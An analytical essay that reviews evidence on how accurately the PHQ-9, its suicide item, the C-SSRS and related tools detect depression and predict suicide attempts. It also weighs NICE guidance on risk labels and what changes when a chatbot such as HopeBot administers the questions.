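The Taiwanese study *Web-based tools can be used reliably to detect patients* resembles the chatbot case more closely because its participants were internet volunteers. The 579 volunteers, mostly young, female and well educated, filled in a purpose-built depression test and were then invited to see a psychiatrist. *A systematic review of online depression screening tools* gives the test's sensitivity as 76.4% and its specificity as 81.8%, a little below the PHQ-9 in clinics. However, those figures are based on only 55 people, and people willing to travel to an interview may differ from those who are not.

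In the same review, agreement between results from two sittings was high when they were up to two weeks apart (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) but much lower at two to four weeks (0.45). Some of the volunteers had probably got better or worse in the meantime. A chatbot user's result from last month is therefore a weak guide to their current symptoms.

Newer studies may improve on this. *Evidence for Digital Mental Health Assessment Tools in the Post–COVID-19 Era* describes a planned review of digital tools tested since October 2021.

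### Careless answers

People who fill in a form unsupervised on their own phone can tap through it without reading. Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Individual Factors on Careless Responding*, looked for careless answers from about 24,000 students at a Chinese medical university, who had filled in the PHQ-9 and three other questionnaires online. They counted an answer as careless if it took less than two seconds.

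Men gave more careless answers than women, and younger students more than older ones. Students with more education also answered more quickly, which the researchers attribute to stigma and perfectionism. A simpler explanation is that they read faster, in which case some of the "careless" answers weren't careless. Students who rushed through the PHQ-9 slowed down at roughly the same questions as everyone else, so they seem to have skimmed it. On the stress and insomnia questionnaires they kept an almost constant pace, so they may not have been reading the questions at all.

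Kuang and colleagues did not measure how the rushing affected scores. It could in principle lower them, since tapping "not at all" nine times gives a score of 0, or raise them, since random answers add up to 13.5 on average, which is a positive screen.

People who have just asked a chatbot whether they are depressed have little reason to rush through a questionnaire. Careless answering is a bigger worry when the chatbot suggests the questionnaire unprompted, or when a university or employer has told someone to fill it in. Shading answers to make a better impression is a different problem, as *More than just noise* points out, and response times wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

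### Groups that the averages may not describe

Negeri and colleagues excluded people under 18, so the 85% figures do not apply to teenagers. They may also be too high for young adults. *Optimal cut-offs of depression screening tools during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the best cut-off among 560 university students was 11, with a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of only 67%. Since 14.5% of the students were depressed, about 29% of positive results would have been correct. The study used a fully structured interview, which may explain part of the lower accuracy.

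Physical illness could raise scores, since it can cause tiredness, poor sleep and loss of appetite without depression. The evidence is mixed. *Diagnostic accuracy of depression questionnaires in adult patients with diabetes* reports a sensitivity of 81.5% and a specificity of 79.7%, but the estimates are so uncertain (57% to 94% for sensitivity) that the questionnaires could be more or less accurate in people with diabetes than in other patients.

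By contrast, *The validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire for screening depression* reports that among 676 South African patients with chronic conditions such as HIV and high blood pressure, a PHQ-9 cut-off of 10 correctly cleared 96.5% of those without depression but detected only 41.6% of those with it. The patients with depression scored an average of just 9.4. Lowering the cut-off to 5 would have detected 80.5% of them, but it would also have wrongly flagged 28% of the others.

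Accuracy also varies by language and country, though not always by much. *Validity of the Spanish-Language Patient Health Questionnaires 2 and 9* pooled studies of the Spanish version and found a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 80%, close to the overall average. In Botswana, *The validity and reliability of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening depression* found a sensitivity of 68.6% and a specificity of 79.6% in primary care. That study used the MINI, so the fair comparison is with the MINI row in the first table, where specificity was 89%.

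Cut-offs tailored to a country or age group can be unreliable. The Spanish studies, for example, had best cut-offs between 5 and 12, and in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, the best cut-off ranged from 3 to 18 across the 100 studies in the pooled database. The typical study included only 28 people with major depression, so the answers of a few of them could shift its best cut-off. A chatbot that keeps the standard cut-off and tells users that it is less certain for some people is more defensible than one that changes the cut-off based on one small study.

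### Shorter questionnaires

Dropping item 9, which asks about suicidal thoughts, hardly affects how well the PHQ-9 detects depression. Negeri and colleagues describe the shortened version, the PHQ-8, as performing "virtually identically" to the PHQ-9. The choice between them therefore depends on whether the chatbot should ask that question.

The PHQ-2 keeps only the questions on low mood and loss of interest and is scored from 0 to 6. In the South African patients, a PHQ-2 score of 3 or more detected 39% of those with depression, almost as many as a score of 10 or more on the full questionnaire. However, it wrongly flagged 8.3% of those without depression, compared with 3.5% for the full questionnaire. Lowering the PHQ-2 cut-off to 2 detected 59.7% of those with depression and wrongly flagged 16.5% of those without it.

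Other short forms have weaker support. *Derivation of a 3-Item Patient Health Questionnaire as a Shortened Survey* tested three items against the full PHQ-9 in an internet survey, with no clinical interviews. A short form that agrees with the PHQ-9 would also reproduce its mistakes. In van Ballegooijen and colleagues' review, a single online question about depression ranked a depressed person above a non-depressed one only 71% of the time.

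Keeping a questionnaire short matters more in a busy clinic than in a chat the user started. The PHQ-2 could still be a useful first step for a chatbot when someone has mentioned poor sleep but not mood, since two questions are easier to justify than nine.

### What a low score does not rule out

A person with major depression who scores below 10 may conclude that nothing is wrong and put off getting help. In the pooled database behind the cut-off study, the middle half of people with major depression scored between 9 and 18, so roughly a quarter scored 9 or less.

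How much a low score should reassure someone depends on how likely they were to be depressed beforehand. Only 2% of low scorers have major depression on the 10% row of the table, compared with 6% on the 25% row and 15% on the 50% row. A low score is good news for most people, but it is least conclusive for the worried people who are most likely to ask for the test. If the questionnaire detects as few cases in some group as it did in the South African clinics, about one in six low scorers on the 25% row would be depressed, rather than about one in 18.

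A chatbot could miss fewer people by using a lower cut-off. Lowering it from 10 to 8 raises sensitivity to 92% but reduces specificity to 74%. Among 1,000 people on the 25% row, this would cut missed cases from 37 to 20 but raise false alarms from 113 to 195. Negeri and colleagues see no clinical reason to prefer the cut-off that maximises sensitivity and specificity combined, and think the choice should depend on what happens to people on each side of the line. A service that runs a chatbot has to weigh missed cases against its staff's time. A general-purpose assistant has no such staff, but the extra people it flags may join the queue at a clinic.

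Using the manual's stricter rule for a provisional diagnosis would make false reassurance more likely. In the German national survey, that rule detected only 38% of the people the interview identified as having a current depressive syndrome.

The simplest remedy is to change how the chatbot words the result. It could tell a user who scored 8 that the score is below the usual cutoff for follow-up, that some people with depression score in this range, and that they should see a professional if the problems last or interfere with daily life. It shouldn't say "You are not depressed", because the PHQ-9 can't support that claim. The unscored question about difficulty is also useful, because a person who finds it extremely difficult to work needs attention even with a score of 8.

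A low total also doesn't mean that nothing is wrong. The questions don't ask about panic, trauma or past mania. Someone who has thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day but reports no other symptom would score 3, which is in the minimal severity band.

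## What suicide questions detect and what they cannot predict

Questions about suicide can be used to detect current suicidal thoughts or to predict later suicide attempts and deaths. A questionnaire can do fairly well at detection and still fail at prediction, because most people with suicidal thoughts never attempt suicide, and some people who had none when they answered develop them later.

Detecting suicidal thoughts is useful even if it doesn't predict suicide. A user who tells a chatbot they wanted to die last night needs a response today, whether or not they would ever have acted on the thought.

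Researchers test detection by comparing people's answers with a clinician's assessment, as they do for depression screeners. To test prediction, they follow people for months or years and count attempts and deaths. Some published figures for item 9 instead come from comparing it with another questionnaire.

### Why item 9 flags so many people

Because item 9 combines thoughts of death with thoughts of self-harm, people in very different situations can give the same answer. Someone with a painful illness who sometimes hopes not to wake up could truthfully answer "several days", which scores 1 point. So could someone who cuts themselves to relieve distress but doesn't want to die, or someone who is planning suicide.

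Chung, Hanley and colleagues (2023), in *A validation study of PHQ-9 suicide item with the Columbia Suicide Severity*, compared item 9 with the C-SSRS in 2,677 American outpatients with mood disorders. Item 9 flagged 846 of them and the C-SSRS flagged 312. Taking the C-SSRS as correct, item 9 had a sensitivity of 74.7%, a specificity of 74.1% and a positive predictive value of 27.5%. About 613 of the 846 patients it flagged were therefore false positives.

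Item 9 also missed about 79 of the 312 people whom the C-SSRS flagged, which is surprising for such a broad question. This is probably because the C-SSRS also covers past suicidal behaviour, whereas item 9 covers only thoughts in the past two weeks. Item 9 did better when the researchers compared it with just the C-SSRS question on suicidal thoughts, which fits this explanation.

Chung and colleagues conclude that mood disorder clinics should use the C-SSRS to identify suicide risk. Their study shows that item 9 and the C-SSRS often disagree, but it can't show that the C-SSRS is right, because the researchers assumed it was from the start.

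*Comparison of Electronic Screening for Suicidal Risk With the Patient Health Questionnaire* (2015) reports on 1,416 outpatients at a psychiatric clinic in Ohio who answered both item 9 and the C-SSRS on a computer. The researchers then looked up what clinicians had written about each patient's suicide risk. Item 9 flagged 343 patients, the C-SSRS flagged 85, and the clinicians judged 20 to be at risk. The C-SSRS identified 19 of those 20 and raised 66 false alarms.

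The study's figures for item 9 look similar to those for the C-SSRS, but they rest on a different reference standard:

| Tool | Patients | Compared with | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positives that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 9 | 2,677 with mood disorders | C-SSRS | 74.7% | 74.1% | 27.5% |
| Item 9 | 1,416 in Ohio | C-SSRS | 92% | About 80% | 23% |
| C-SSRS | 1,416 in Ohio | Clinicians' notes | 95% | 95% | 22% |

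Item 9's 92% sensitivity means that it caught 78 of the 85 patients whom the C-SSRS flagged. (Its published specificity is 81%, but the denominator of 1,376 doesn't match either reference standard. The other counts give 80%.) Item 9 would look much worse against the clinicians' notes. Even if it had caught all 20 patients the notes identified as at risk, only 20 of its 343 positives, or 6%, would have been correct.

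The C-SSRS's 95% sensitivity is based on only 20 patients, so the true figure could be anywhere from 75% to 100%. It may also have correctly detected suicidal thoughts in many of the 66 patients counted as false alarms. The clinicians were judging risk, so a patient who truthfully reported a suicidal thought but seemed safe to the psychiatrist would count as a false alarm.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the chatbot does after a positive answer to item 9. If it only asks a few more specific questions, a false alarm takes a minute of the user's time. If it immediately lists emergency numbers and ends the conversation, then based on the studies above, roughly three in four of the people who get that response may not need it. Those who do need help might learn to answer "not at all" next time.

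### Suicide questions without an interviewer

The Ohio study is the most useful evidence on a computerised C-SSRS because it compared patients' own answers with a clinician's judgement, but it took place in a psychiatric clinic, where every patient was already in care. The online Mexican version of the scale was tested on a population sample, and *Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale: Evidence of Construct Validity in Argentinians* (Flores-Kanter, Alesandrini and Alvarado, 2023) studied 516 adults aged 18 to 75. The Argentinian answers were consistent with one another, and they fell into grades of severity and related to other measures as expected. These results are encouraging, but without interviews they do not show how many suicidal people the questions would miss.

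A person filling in a form alone also has to decide what the words mean. *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* tested how often people get this wrong. Participants answered one question about whether they had ever attempted suicide, then described what had happened, and trained coders classified the descriptions. Of those who said yes, 10.7% had not made an attempt. Of those who said no, 6.4% had made one, and another 8.3% had started one that they or someone else stopped.

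Follow-up questions with definitions and more answer options reduced false positives to 4.8% and missed attempts to 4.2%. This supports using the longer C-SSRS rather than a single question. A chatbot could also explain what counts as an attempt when a user is unsure, as a human interviewer would.

The other widely used tool is the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions, or ASQ, which American researchers developed for young people in emergency departments. Its four yes-or-no questions cover wishing to be dead, feeling that one's family would be better off if one were dead, thoughts of killing oneself, and any past attempt. Anyone who answers yes to any of them is then asked whether they are having thoughts of suicide right now.

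Horowitz, Bridge and colleagues tested the ASQ in 2012 on 524 emergency patients aged 10 to 21 and reported a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 88%. The reference standard was again a questionnaire, the longer Suicidal Ideation Questionnaire, so the figures show that four questions can stand in for a longer form. Hospital staff usually read the ASQ aloud and can see the patient's face. Its accuracy could be quite different for a teenager typing alone at home, so a developer would have to test it in that setting.

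### Telling a machine or telling a person

A questionnaire can detect only what people are willing to report. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, guidance for mental health practitioners, warns that people may deny suicidal thoughts out of shame or fear, and that fear of being sent to hospital often keeps them silent. It tells practitioners not to take a denial at face value.

A chatbot might reduce the shame of admitting to suicidal thoughts, since there is nobody to look shocked. In a 2014 experiment by Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, people talked to an on-screen interviewer about their health. Those who thought a computer controlled the interviewer reported less fear of disclosure than those who thought a person controlled it. But the experiment was not about suicide, and admitting to a suicidal plan can have consequences that admitting to low mood does not.

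The fear of consequences may be as strong with a machine as with a person. A user might worry that a company will keep the answer or call the police. When the Ohio researchers surveyed 100 patients, most accepted the computerised questions, but some worried about confidentiality and whether anybody would follow up.

The Ohio results do not prove that people are more honest with a computer. Although 85 patients screened positive on the computer and clinicians recorded only 20 as at risk, the patients were reporting thoughts and behaviour, while the clinicians were judging danger. A fair test would randomly assign people to answer the same questions from a chatbot or a person.

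Timing probably matters too. One adviser on NHS England's guidance had found it difficult to describe his feelings and needed time to build trust. A chatbot that asks about suicide after listening for a while may get a more accurate answer than one that opens with a form, though this too is an untested guess.

### Whether asking puts the idea in someone's head

NHS England tells practitioners that talking openly about suicide does not plant the idea and often brings relief, because it shows people that they can talk about it. This matters for chatbots because developers may hesitate to ask about suicide for fear of causing it.

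The best-known trial found no evidence that asking about suicide causes suicidal thoughts. In 2005 Gould and colleagues reported on 2,342 American high-school students, whom they had randomly assigned to a survey with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, 4.7% of the students who had been asked reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The students who had been asked were also no more distressed. The one trial of suicide screening that the USPSTF found, in adults who had screened positive for depression, had a similar result.

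These trials make it unlikely that a few direct questions commonly cause suicidal thoughts, but they were too small to rule out rare harm. Neither tested a chatbot that keeps raising the subject with someone who has already said no. They also did not test whether receiving a depression score after the questions affects suicidal thoughts.

The worry that asking about suicide could plant the idea hardly applies to a user who has already brought it up, and avoiding the subject would be stranger than asking about it.

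### Attempts and deaths after "not at all"

*Risk of Suicide Attempt and Suicide Death Following Completion of the Patient Health Questionnaire* (Simon, Coleman and colleagues, 2016) is the largest test described here of item 9 as a predictor. It linked 1.2 million questionnaires from about 510,000 adult outpatients in four American health systems to later records of self-harm and to death certificates.

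Item 9 was a good guide to risk across a group. Over two years, about 0.5% of people who answered "not at all" attempted suicide, compared with 3.5% of those who answered "nearly every day". The risk of dying by suicide rose from about 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500. The extra risk shrank over time but remained after 18 months, so a positive answer is a reason to offer lasting support as well as immediate help.

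The same data are much less useful for predicting what an individual will do. Even among people with such thoughts nearly every day, only about 1 in 500 attempted suicide within a week, and about 1 in 10,000 died by suicide. People who had answered "not at all" accounted for 39% of the 1,145 attempts within 30 days of a questionnaire and 28 of the 78 deaths (36%).

Raising the threshold so that only "more than half the days" and "nearly every day" count as positive doesn't help. About 3% of the people flagged then attempt suicide within two years, instead of just under 2%, but the question catches only about 35% of attempts in the following month. Simon and colleagues conclude that short-term prediction is not feasible. They also point out that a 3% risk is similar to the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat and high blood pressure, which doctors take seriously without claiming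 to know which patients will have a stroke.

Clinicians in these health systems usually saw the answers and could act on them. If their help prevented some attempts, item 9 would look like a weaker predictor than it is.

Also, some of the apparent misses were not suicide attempts. Ludman, Simon and colleagues reviewed medical records from one of the four systems for *Reevaluating Sensitivity of Self-Reported Suicidal Ideation* (2018). They found 51 diagnoses of self-inflicted injury or poisoning within 60 days after a "not at all" answer. Clinicians had clearly judged only 16 to be intentional. Another 22 involved things like insect bites, an allergy injection, pepper spray or the side effects of a medicine.

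If the same 31% applied to the larger study, and about 90% of the attempts after a positive answer were real, "not at all" would have preceded roughly 18% of true attempts, well below the usual figure of 39%. This estimate is rough because the records came from one system, a later period and a different coding scheme.

It does much less to explain the deaths, because the data on those came from death certificates. Among US Veterans Health Administration patients who died by suicide, an even higher share, 72%, had answered "not at all" on their last questionnaire.

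Some of these people presumably hid suicidal thoughts that they might have disclosed if asked a better question or by someone they trusted more. Others may have answered truthfully because the thoughts had not yet occurred, in which case no wording would have detected them. According to NHS England, there is evidence that many people who act on a suicidal impulse had no plan or intention of doing so even minutes earlier.

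### Adding more suicide questions

Evidence from primary care does not show that asking directly about suicide predicts attempts better than a depression questionnaire. *Improving Suicide Risk Screening to Identify the Highest Risk Patients*, by Bryan, Allen and colleagues, starts from the problem that over 95% of patients who screen positive on item 9 of the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire neither attempt suicide nor die by it. For *Does suicide risk screening improve the identification of primary care patients*, the same group gave 2,744 patients at six American military clinics the PHQ-9 and separate questions about thoughts of killing themselves, then telephoned them over the next year to ask about attempts.

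The full PHQ-9 correctly identified more of the patients who later attempted suicide than questions about suicidal thoughts in the past week or month did. For attempts within three months, it also did better than a question about lifetime suicidal thoughts, but the lifetime question did better at six and twelve months. Bryan and colleagues conclude that adding suicide screening for everyone is unlikely to improve much on the PHQ-9.

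This was a convenience sample of military personnel, relatives and retirees, so the ranking of the questions might differ elsewhere. A test that flags more people will also tend to catch more of those who attempt suicide, and the PHQ-9 flags people for tiredness and poor sleep as well as for thoughts of death. Up to a third of patients who reported suicidal thoughts did not screen positive for depression, so a chatbot that asked only about depression could easily miss their suicidal thoughts.

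Past suicidal behaviour seems to predict later attempts better than present suicidal thoughts do, at least in teenagers. *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* examined a 13-item version for teenagers in one health system in the north-eastern United States. The extra items improved prediction over the nine core ones, and the strongest single predictor was the item on past suicidal behaviour, which the standard PHQ-9 does not include.

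The C-SSRS asks about the past, but it is not a proven predictor for adults in general. Lindh, Waern and colleagues (2018) note in *Short term risk of non-fatal and fatal suicidal behaviours* that researchers had mainly tested its predictions on young Americans.

### Why a high-risk label is usually wrong

Scales designed to measure suicide risk have done little better. *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (2017) pooled studies of such scales and found that 5.5% of people rated as high risk later died by suicide. The figure for self-harm was 26.3%, or 16.1% in the high-quality studies. The review concluded that no high-risk classification was clinically useful.

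*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records, most of them from hospitals and health systems, and found that the algorithms were no better than the older scales. The algorithms' specificity was high, at 91% to 95%, but their sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% depending on the outcome and the type of study. Most of the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias.

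The main obstacle is that suicide is rare. Suppose an algorithm flags people who will go on to harm themselves ten times as often as people who won't, which is about the best that Spittal and colleagues found on average. A flag then multiplies the odds by ten. What that means for the person flagged depends on where the odds started:

| Who is assessed, and for what | Risk over one year | Risk after a high-risk flag |
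|---|---|---|
| General population, suicide | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| People leaving hospital after self-harm, suicide | 2% | 17% |
| People leaving hospital after self-harm, further self-harm | 16% | 66% |

If a chatbot is open to everybody and knows nothing else about a user, that user belongs near the top row, where 999 of every 1,000 high-risk labels would be wrong. Users who mention a recent overdose belong further down, but the overdose itself is already a good reason to offer them help.

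Risk assessments also miss people who go on to die by suicide. According to NHS England guidance, 17 people die by suicide in the UK each day. Five of them are in contact with mental health services, and four of those five had been assessed as low or no risk at their last contact. NHS England calls this the "low-risk paradox" and treats it as proof that prediction tools don't work.

The paradox is weaker evidence against risk labels than it sounds, because a low-risk group can have more deaths simply by being much larger. If 90,000 of 100,000 patients were labelled low risk, with a two-year risk of death of 0.04%, and the other 10,000 were labelled high risk, with a risk of 0.19%, there would be 36 deaths in the low-risk group and 19 in the high-risk group. About two-thirds of the deaths would be in the low-risk group, even though patients labelled high risk were almost five times as likely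 to die. The 80% figure also doesn't show whether the low ratings came from a scale or a clinician's own judgement.

Even so, a service that helped only the high-risk group in the example would miss two-thirds of the deaths. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict*, an annotated list of studies, includes an estimate that helping only the people whom hospitals rate as high risk would prevent fewer than a fifth of repeat self-harm episodes.

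### NICE's advice and the case against it

NICE's *Self-harm* (2022), the English guideline also known as NG225, tells staff not to use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. It also tells them not to sort people into low, medium and high risk for either purpose. It says staff should focus on what the person needs and how to keep them safe, and mental health professionals should write a "risk formulation", an account of the person's particular dangers and strengths that feeds into a care plan.

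Little evidence supports the rules. NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) looked for studies that compared using risk assessment with not using it, and found none. It instead used two British studies that compared different professionals, though it acknowledges that neither met its inclusion criteria. One compared emergency department staff with mental health staff, and the other compared nurses with psychiatrists. In both studies, the two groups differed little in how well they identified people who would harm themselves again.

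The committee therefore relied mostly on its members' experience. They had seen services refuse treatment to people who were not rated as high risk, and they worried that a label makes risk look fixed when it can change quickly. They also decided that new research was unlikely to change practice, so they didn't recommend any.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, object to almost every step of this. They argue that NICE considered only evidence on whether tools improve patients' outcomes, which is scarce throughout medicine, and so excluded a large body of research on how accurately tools predict, yet still drew firm conclusions about accuracy. They accept that denial of care is a serious concern, but point out that clinicians without a scale also turn people away, and that nobody has shown that scales make this more common.

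They also criticise NHS England because in 2025 it extended the advice from people who have self-harmed to everyone in mental health care without a new evidence review. They contrast this with the 2024 guideline from the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense, which supports screening with validated tools and makes prediction models a research priority.

Researchers on both sides of this debate have an interest in its outcome. Fazel helped develop OxRisk, a family of prediction models, and declares this. Nav Kapur, whose research underpins the NHS England guidance, led one of the two studies in the NICE review and co-wrote the machine-learning review by Spittal and colleagues.

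The critics are right that NICE should not have based firm rules on two studies of a different question, and it was odd to decline further research on a subject with so little of it. But the accuracy research they wanted included mostly supports NICE's narrower point that a high-risk or low-risk label is a poor guide to what one person will do. The critics' stronger point is that a model could predict poorly and still help if it prompted staff to talk to people they would otherwise have missed. Only trials can show whether that happens, and one American trial of a suicide prediction model in mental health clinics is under way.

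### A chatbot that says "low risk"

Published versions of the C-SSRS sort people into low, moderate and high risk, so a chatbot that administers the scale could end by telling the user "your risk is low". Under NICE's guidance for England, a health service's chatbot should not do this or use the label to decide who gets a call back. NICE wrote the guidance for people who have self-harmed and the staff who see them, so it doesn't directly cover a general-purpose assistant. Its reasons still apply to one, because a user who is told "low risk" may decide not to contact a doctor or a helpline.

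Seyedsalehi and Fazel would not support such a chatbot at present either, because they oppose introducing tools before researchers have validated them in new patients and measured their effect on decisions and outcomes. A model built on hospital records would have to pass both tests again among people who talk to a chatbot. If it passed, these critics would presumably allow the label, but the current guideline would still forbid using it to predict suicide or allocate treatment.

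A chatbot can still act on what a user has just disclosed. If someone says they have a plan for tonight, the plan is reason enough to respond urgently, without a forecast. NICE itself expects emergency staff to establish quickly whether there is an immediate concern about safety. But a "no" to every question can't show that someone is safe, so a service that speeds up help after a worrying answer should be slow to withdraw it after a reassuring one.

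The chatbot can also describe the user's answers without predicting what the user will do. It might say that the user has mentioned wishing to be dead but has not described a plan, explain that such thoughts can change quickly, and list where to get help if they do. It could then ask a more open question, such as one NHS England suggests, "What is on your mind at the moment about suicide?" NHS England advises asking specific questions about thoughts, intent and plans only as part of a wider conversation, because they are never enough by themselves.

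A general-purpose assistant is more like a teacher than a psychiatrist, and NICE has separate advice for teachers and other people outside health care who are approached by someone who has self-harmed. NICE advises them to treat the person with respect, deal with any urgent physical need, seek advice from a health professional, and make sure the person knows about sources of support such as crisis lines. The advice does not include rating the person's risk.

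## What changes when a chatbot asks the questions

The accuracy figures for the PHQ-9 come mostly from people who read fixed questions and chose one of four fixed answers to each. The second premise of the argument for offering a screener is that the questionnaire stays accurate when a chatbot asks the questions.

A web form shows every user the same words and adds up the points correctly. A language model writes a new message each time, so it can alter a question, explain it badly or misread the reply. It can also do things a form can't, such as ask what a vague answer means. Studies have to measure whether this makes the scores more or less accurate, and most so far have compared a chatbot's score with a form's score rather than with a diagnosis.

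### One question in two wordings

Item 3 of the PHQ-9 is "Trouble falling or staying asleep, or sleeping too much", as reprinted in *Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026), a study of how language models interpret ambiguous statements. A chatbot that followed the questionnaire would ask how often this had bothered the user over the last two weeks and offer the four standard answers. One designed to sound natural might instead ask, "Have you been having trouble sleeping lately?"

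If a chatbot asks whether someone has had trouble sleeping lately, a person who sleeps eleven hours a day could truthfully answer no, even though the original question also covers sleeping too much. "Lately" could mean the past few days or the past few months. A plain yes also leaves out how often the problem occurs, so the chatbot has to ask again or guess whether to score the answer 1, 2 or 3.

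Small errors like these can change a result. The invented user from earlier, who scored 12, would score 9, a negative screen, if the chatbot's wording or scoring took one point off three of the nine answers. Random errors partly cancel out, but wording that always drops the same half of a question pushes scores in one direction.

The conversation before the questionnaire might also affect the answers. Someone who has just described the worst day of their month may rate the past two weeks by that day, while a comforting conversation could lift their mood and lower their score. Both effects are guesses until researchers test them by randomly varying what comes before the first question.

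### Turning replies into points

People in a chat tend to answer in sentences, which can be hard to match to the questionnaire options. "Most nights, I suppose" could mean "more than half the days" or "nearly every day". Some systems avoid this problem by not accepting free text. *Digital Humans for Depression Assessment and Intervention Support*, a review of on-screen characters that assess depression, describes characters that repeat a question until the user gives one of the listed answers. The system then doesn't have to interpret the reply, but a user who hears the same question three times may pick any answer to move on.

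Language models can score free text fairly well overall and still get individual symptoms wrong. *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* tested ChatGPT on transcripts of people playing patients, using the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, which clinicians normally score after an interview. ChatGPT's total scores showed excellent agreement, but human experts did better on single items. ChatGPT repeatedly rated insomnia and physical symptoms too high and occasionally added up the points wrongly. Errors on single items matter most for item 9 of the PHQ-9, because one answer there should change what the chatbot does next.

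Arithmetic errors are the easiest of these to fix, since ordinary code can add up nine numbers, but leading explanations are harder. If a user asks what "little interest or pleasure" means and the chatbot gives the example of seeing friends, someone who still sees friends but has given up everything else might answer "not at all". A chatbot that replies "it sounds like that's nearly every day" is practically choosing the answer for the user. Neither mistake shows up in the final score, so somebody has to read the transcripts to find them.

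### Chatbots before language models

Chatbots gave depression questionnaires for years before language models made free conversation possible. Tess, for example, did so in a 2021 study that did not check the scores against interviews.

*Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes several other chatbots. Perla, a Spanish-language chatbot, recognised about 200 phrases for each question, and 108 of its 276 participants also filled in a web version of the PHQ-9. Marcus interpreted typed answers from 81 American college students, only 18% of whom preferred it to the ordinary form. IGOR's users answered with buttons, and it sent their total score to a clinician without showing it to them.

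Most of these systems followed a script, so they tell us little about current chatbots. The script made them stiff, but it also meant that everyone got the same questions. Users didn't always finish. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a review of 18 studies by Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues (2026), reports that 168 of the 222 people who used a chatbot called Tabatha completed the PHQ-9.

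### HopeBot

HopeBot, which Guo and colleagues built at University College London, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It starts with up to 20 turns of open conversation, then asks the nine questions in order and gives the user a score and advice.

Before each reply, the program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's last message and adds at most six to the model's instructions. The collection includes 34 transcripts of cognitive behavioural therapy sessions (some are simulations from YouTube), a therapists' guide, sample supportive conversations, and lists of British and Chinese helplines. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to keep the model's replies close to these documents.

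During the questionnaire, HopeBot uses GPT-4o to sort each reply into one of the four standard answers. If a reply is vague, such as "maybe sometimes?", HopeBot offers the standard options. Separate code then assigns the points and adds them up, which prevents GPT-4o from miscalculating the total, though it can still misclassify an answer.

In spring 2025, 132 adults, 68 recruited in the UK and 64 in China, filled in the ordinary PHQ-9 and then answered it again with the chatbot HopeBot. The intraclass correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated scores, was 0.92 (0.91 in the preprint, *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot*). About 45% of people got identical scores, the median difference was 1 point, and neither version gave consistently higher scores.

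Some people's scores on the form and with HopeBot differed by more than these averages. The researchers' limits of agreement, which should cover the differences for 95% of people, ran from about 4 points below to 4 points above. Someone who scored 12 on the form could therefore plausibly score anywhere from 8 to 16 with HopeBot. Thirty-seven people (28%) moved into a neighbouring severity band. On the form, 39 people scored 10 or more, compared with 37 with HopeBot, but these totals don't show how many people crossed that threshold in each direction.

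A 4-point gap is close to the 4.4 points that the German DISCOVER trial allowed for measurement error between two sittings. But HopeBot's participants gave both sets of answers in one session, too soon for their symptoms to change, so we might have hoped for a smaller gap.

The intraclass correlation of 0.92 is also partly due to the spread of scores in the sample. This statistic compares the differences between people with the differences between each person's two scores, so it tends to be higher when some people score 0 and others 20. It was 0.785 among those who scored 10 or more on the form, the people for whom the score matters most.

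About 70% of participants preferred HopeBot to filling in the form alone. A third asked it to explain something, and nearly all of them found the explanation helpful. Of the 75 people who said which score they trusted more, 53 chose HopeBot's, often because it had given them guidance or examples. Some of those who trusted the form more said that HopeBot's prompts had made them overthink. Either group could be right, since an example that makes a question clearer can also influence the answer.

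The conversation took about 25 minutes, compared with two or three for the form. That may suit someone who wants to talk, but it is a long time to take for a score only slightly better than the form's.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Close agreement between HopeBot and the form suggests that HopeBot shares most of the form's strengths and weaknesses, but it can't show that HopeBot is accurate, because nobody interviewed the participants to find out whether they were depressed. If a person with major depression scored 7 on both versions, the scores would agree perfectly even though both versions had missed a case.

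Even the agreement between the form and HopeBot may be inflated, because participants always completed the form first and could remember and repeat their answers. The survey in the preprint also asked them to enter both totals, so they evidently knew their score on the form, perhaps before they started chatting. Guo and colleagues could have reduced this problem by having half the participants start with HopeBot or by leaving some days between the two versions.

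The researchers also excluded 59 of the 191 people who enrolled. Of these, 32 left too much of the survey unfinished, 12 gave incoherent or AI-generated answers, and 15 gave very short or copied answers to the open questions. These rules are sensible for a survey of opinions but risky for a test of a depression screener. Exhausted, depressed people may well give up or reply in single words, and their answers might be the hardest for a model to score.

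The people who remained were not typical of the public. About 89% had a degree, and 70% scored below 10 on the form. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the result may not hold for newer ones, which may well interpret replies better but could also reword questions differently.

### A conversational Beck screener checked against diagnoses

In Zhengzhou, Jin and colleagues compared scores on a chatbot version of the Beck screener with a psychiatrist's diagnosis. With a cut-off of 3, the chatbot flagged 25 of the 28 people with depression and 10 of the 87 without it. Participants took the chatbot screener and the PHQ-9 in varying order, and the assistants who ran the sessions did not know the diagnoses.

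Jin and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The chatbot's kappa with the diagnosis was 0.72, compared with 0.55 for the PHQ-9 at its best cut-off of 5. (The paper says that the PHQ-9 agreed with the diagnosis in 71.4% of cases, but that figure is its sensitivity. The counts imply agreement in 82.6%.)

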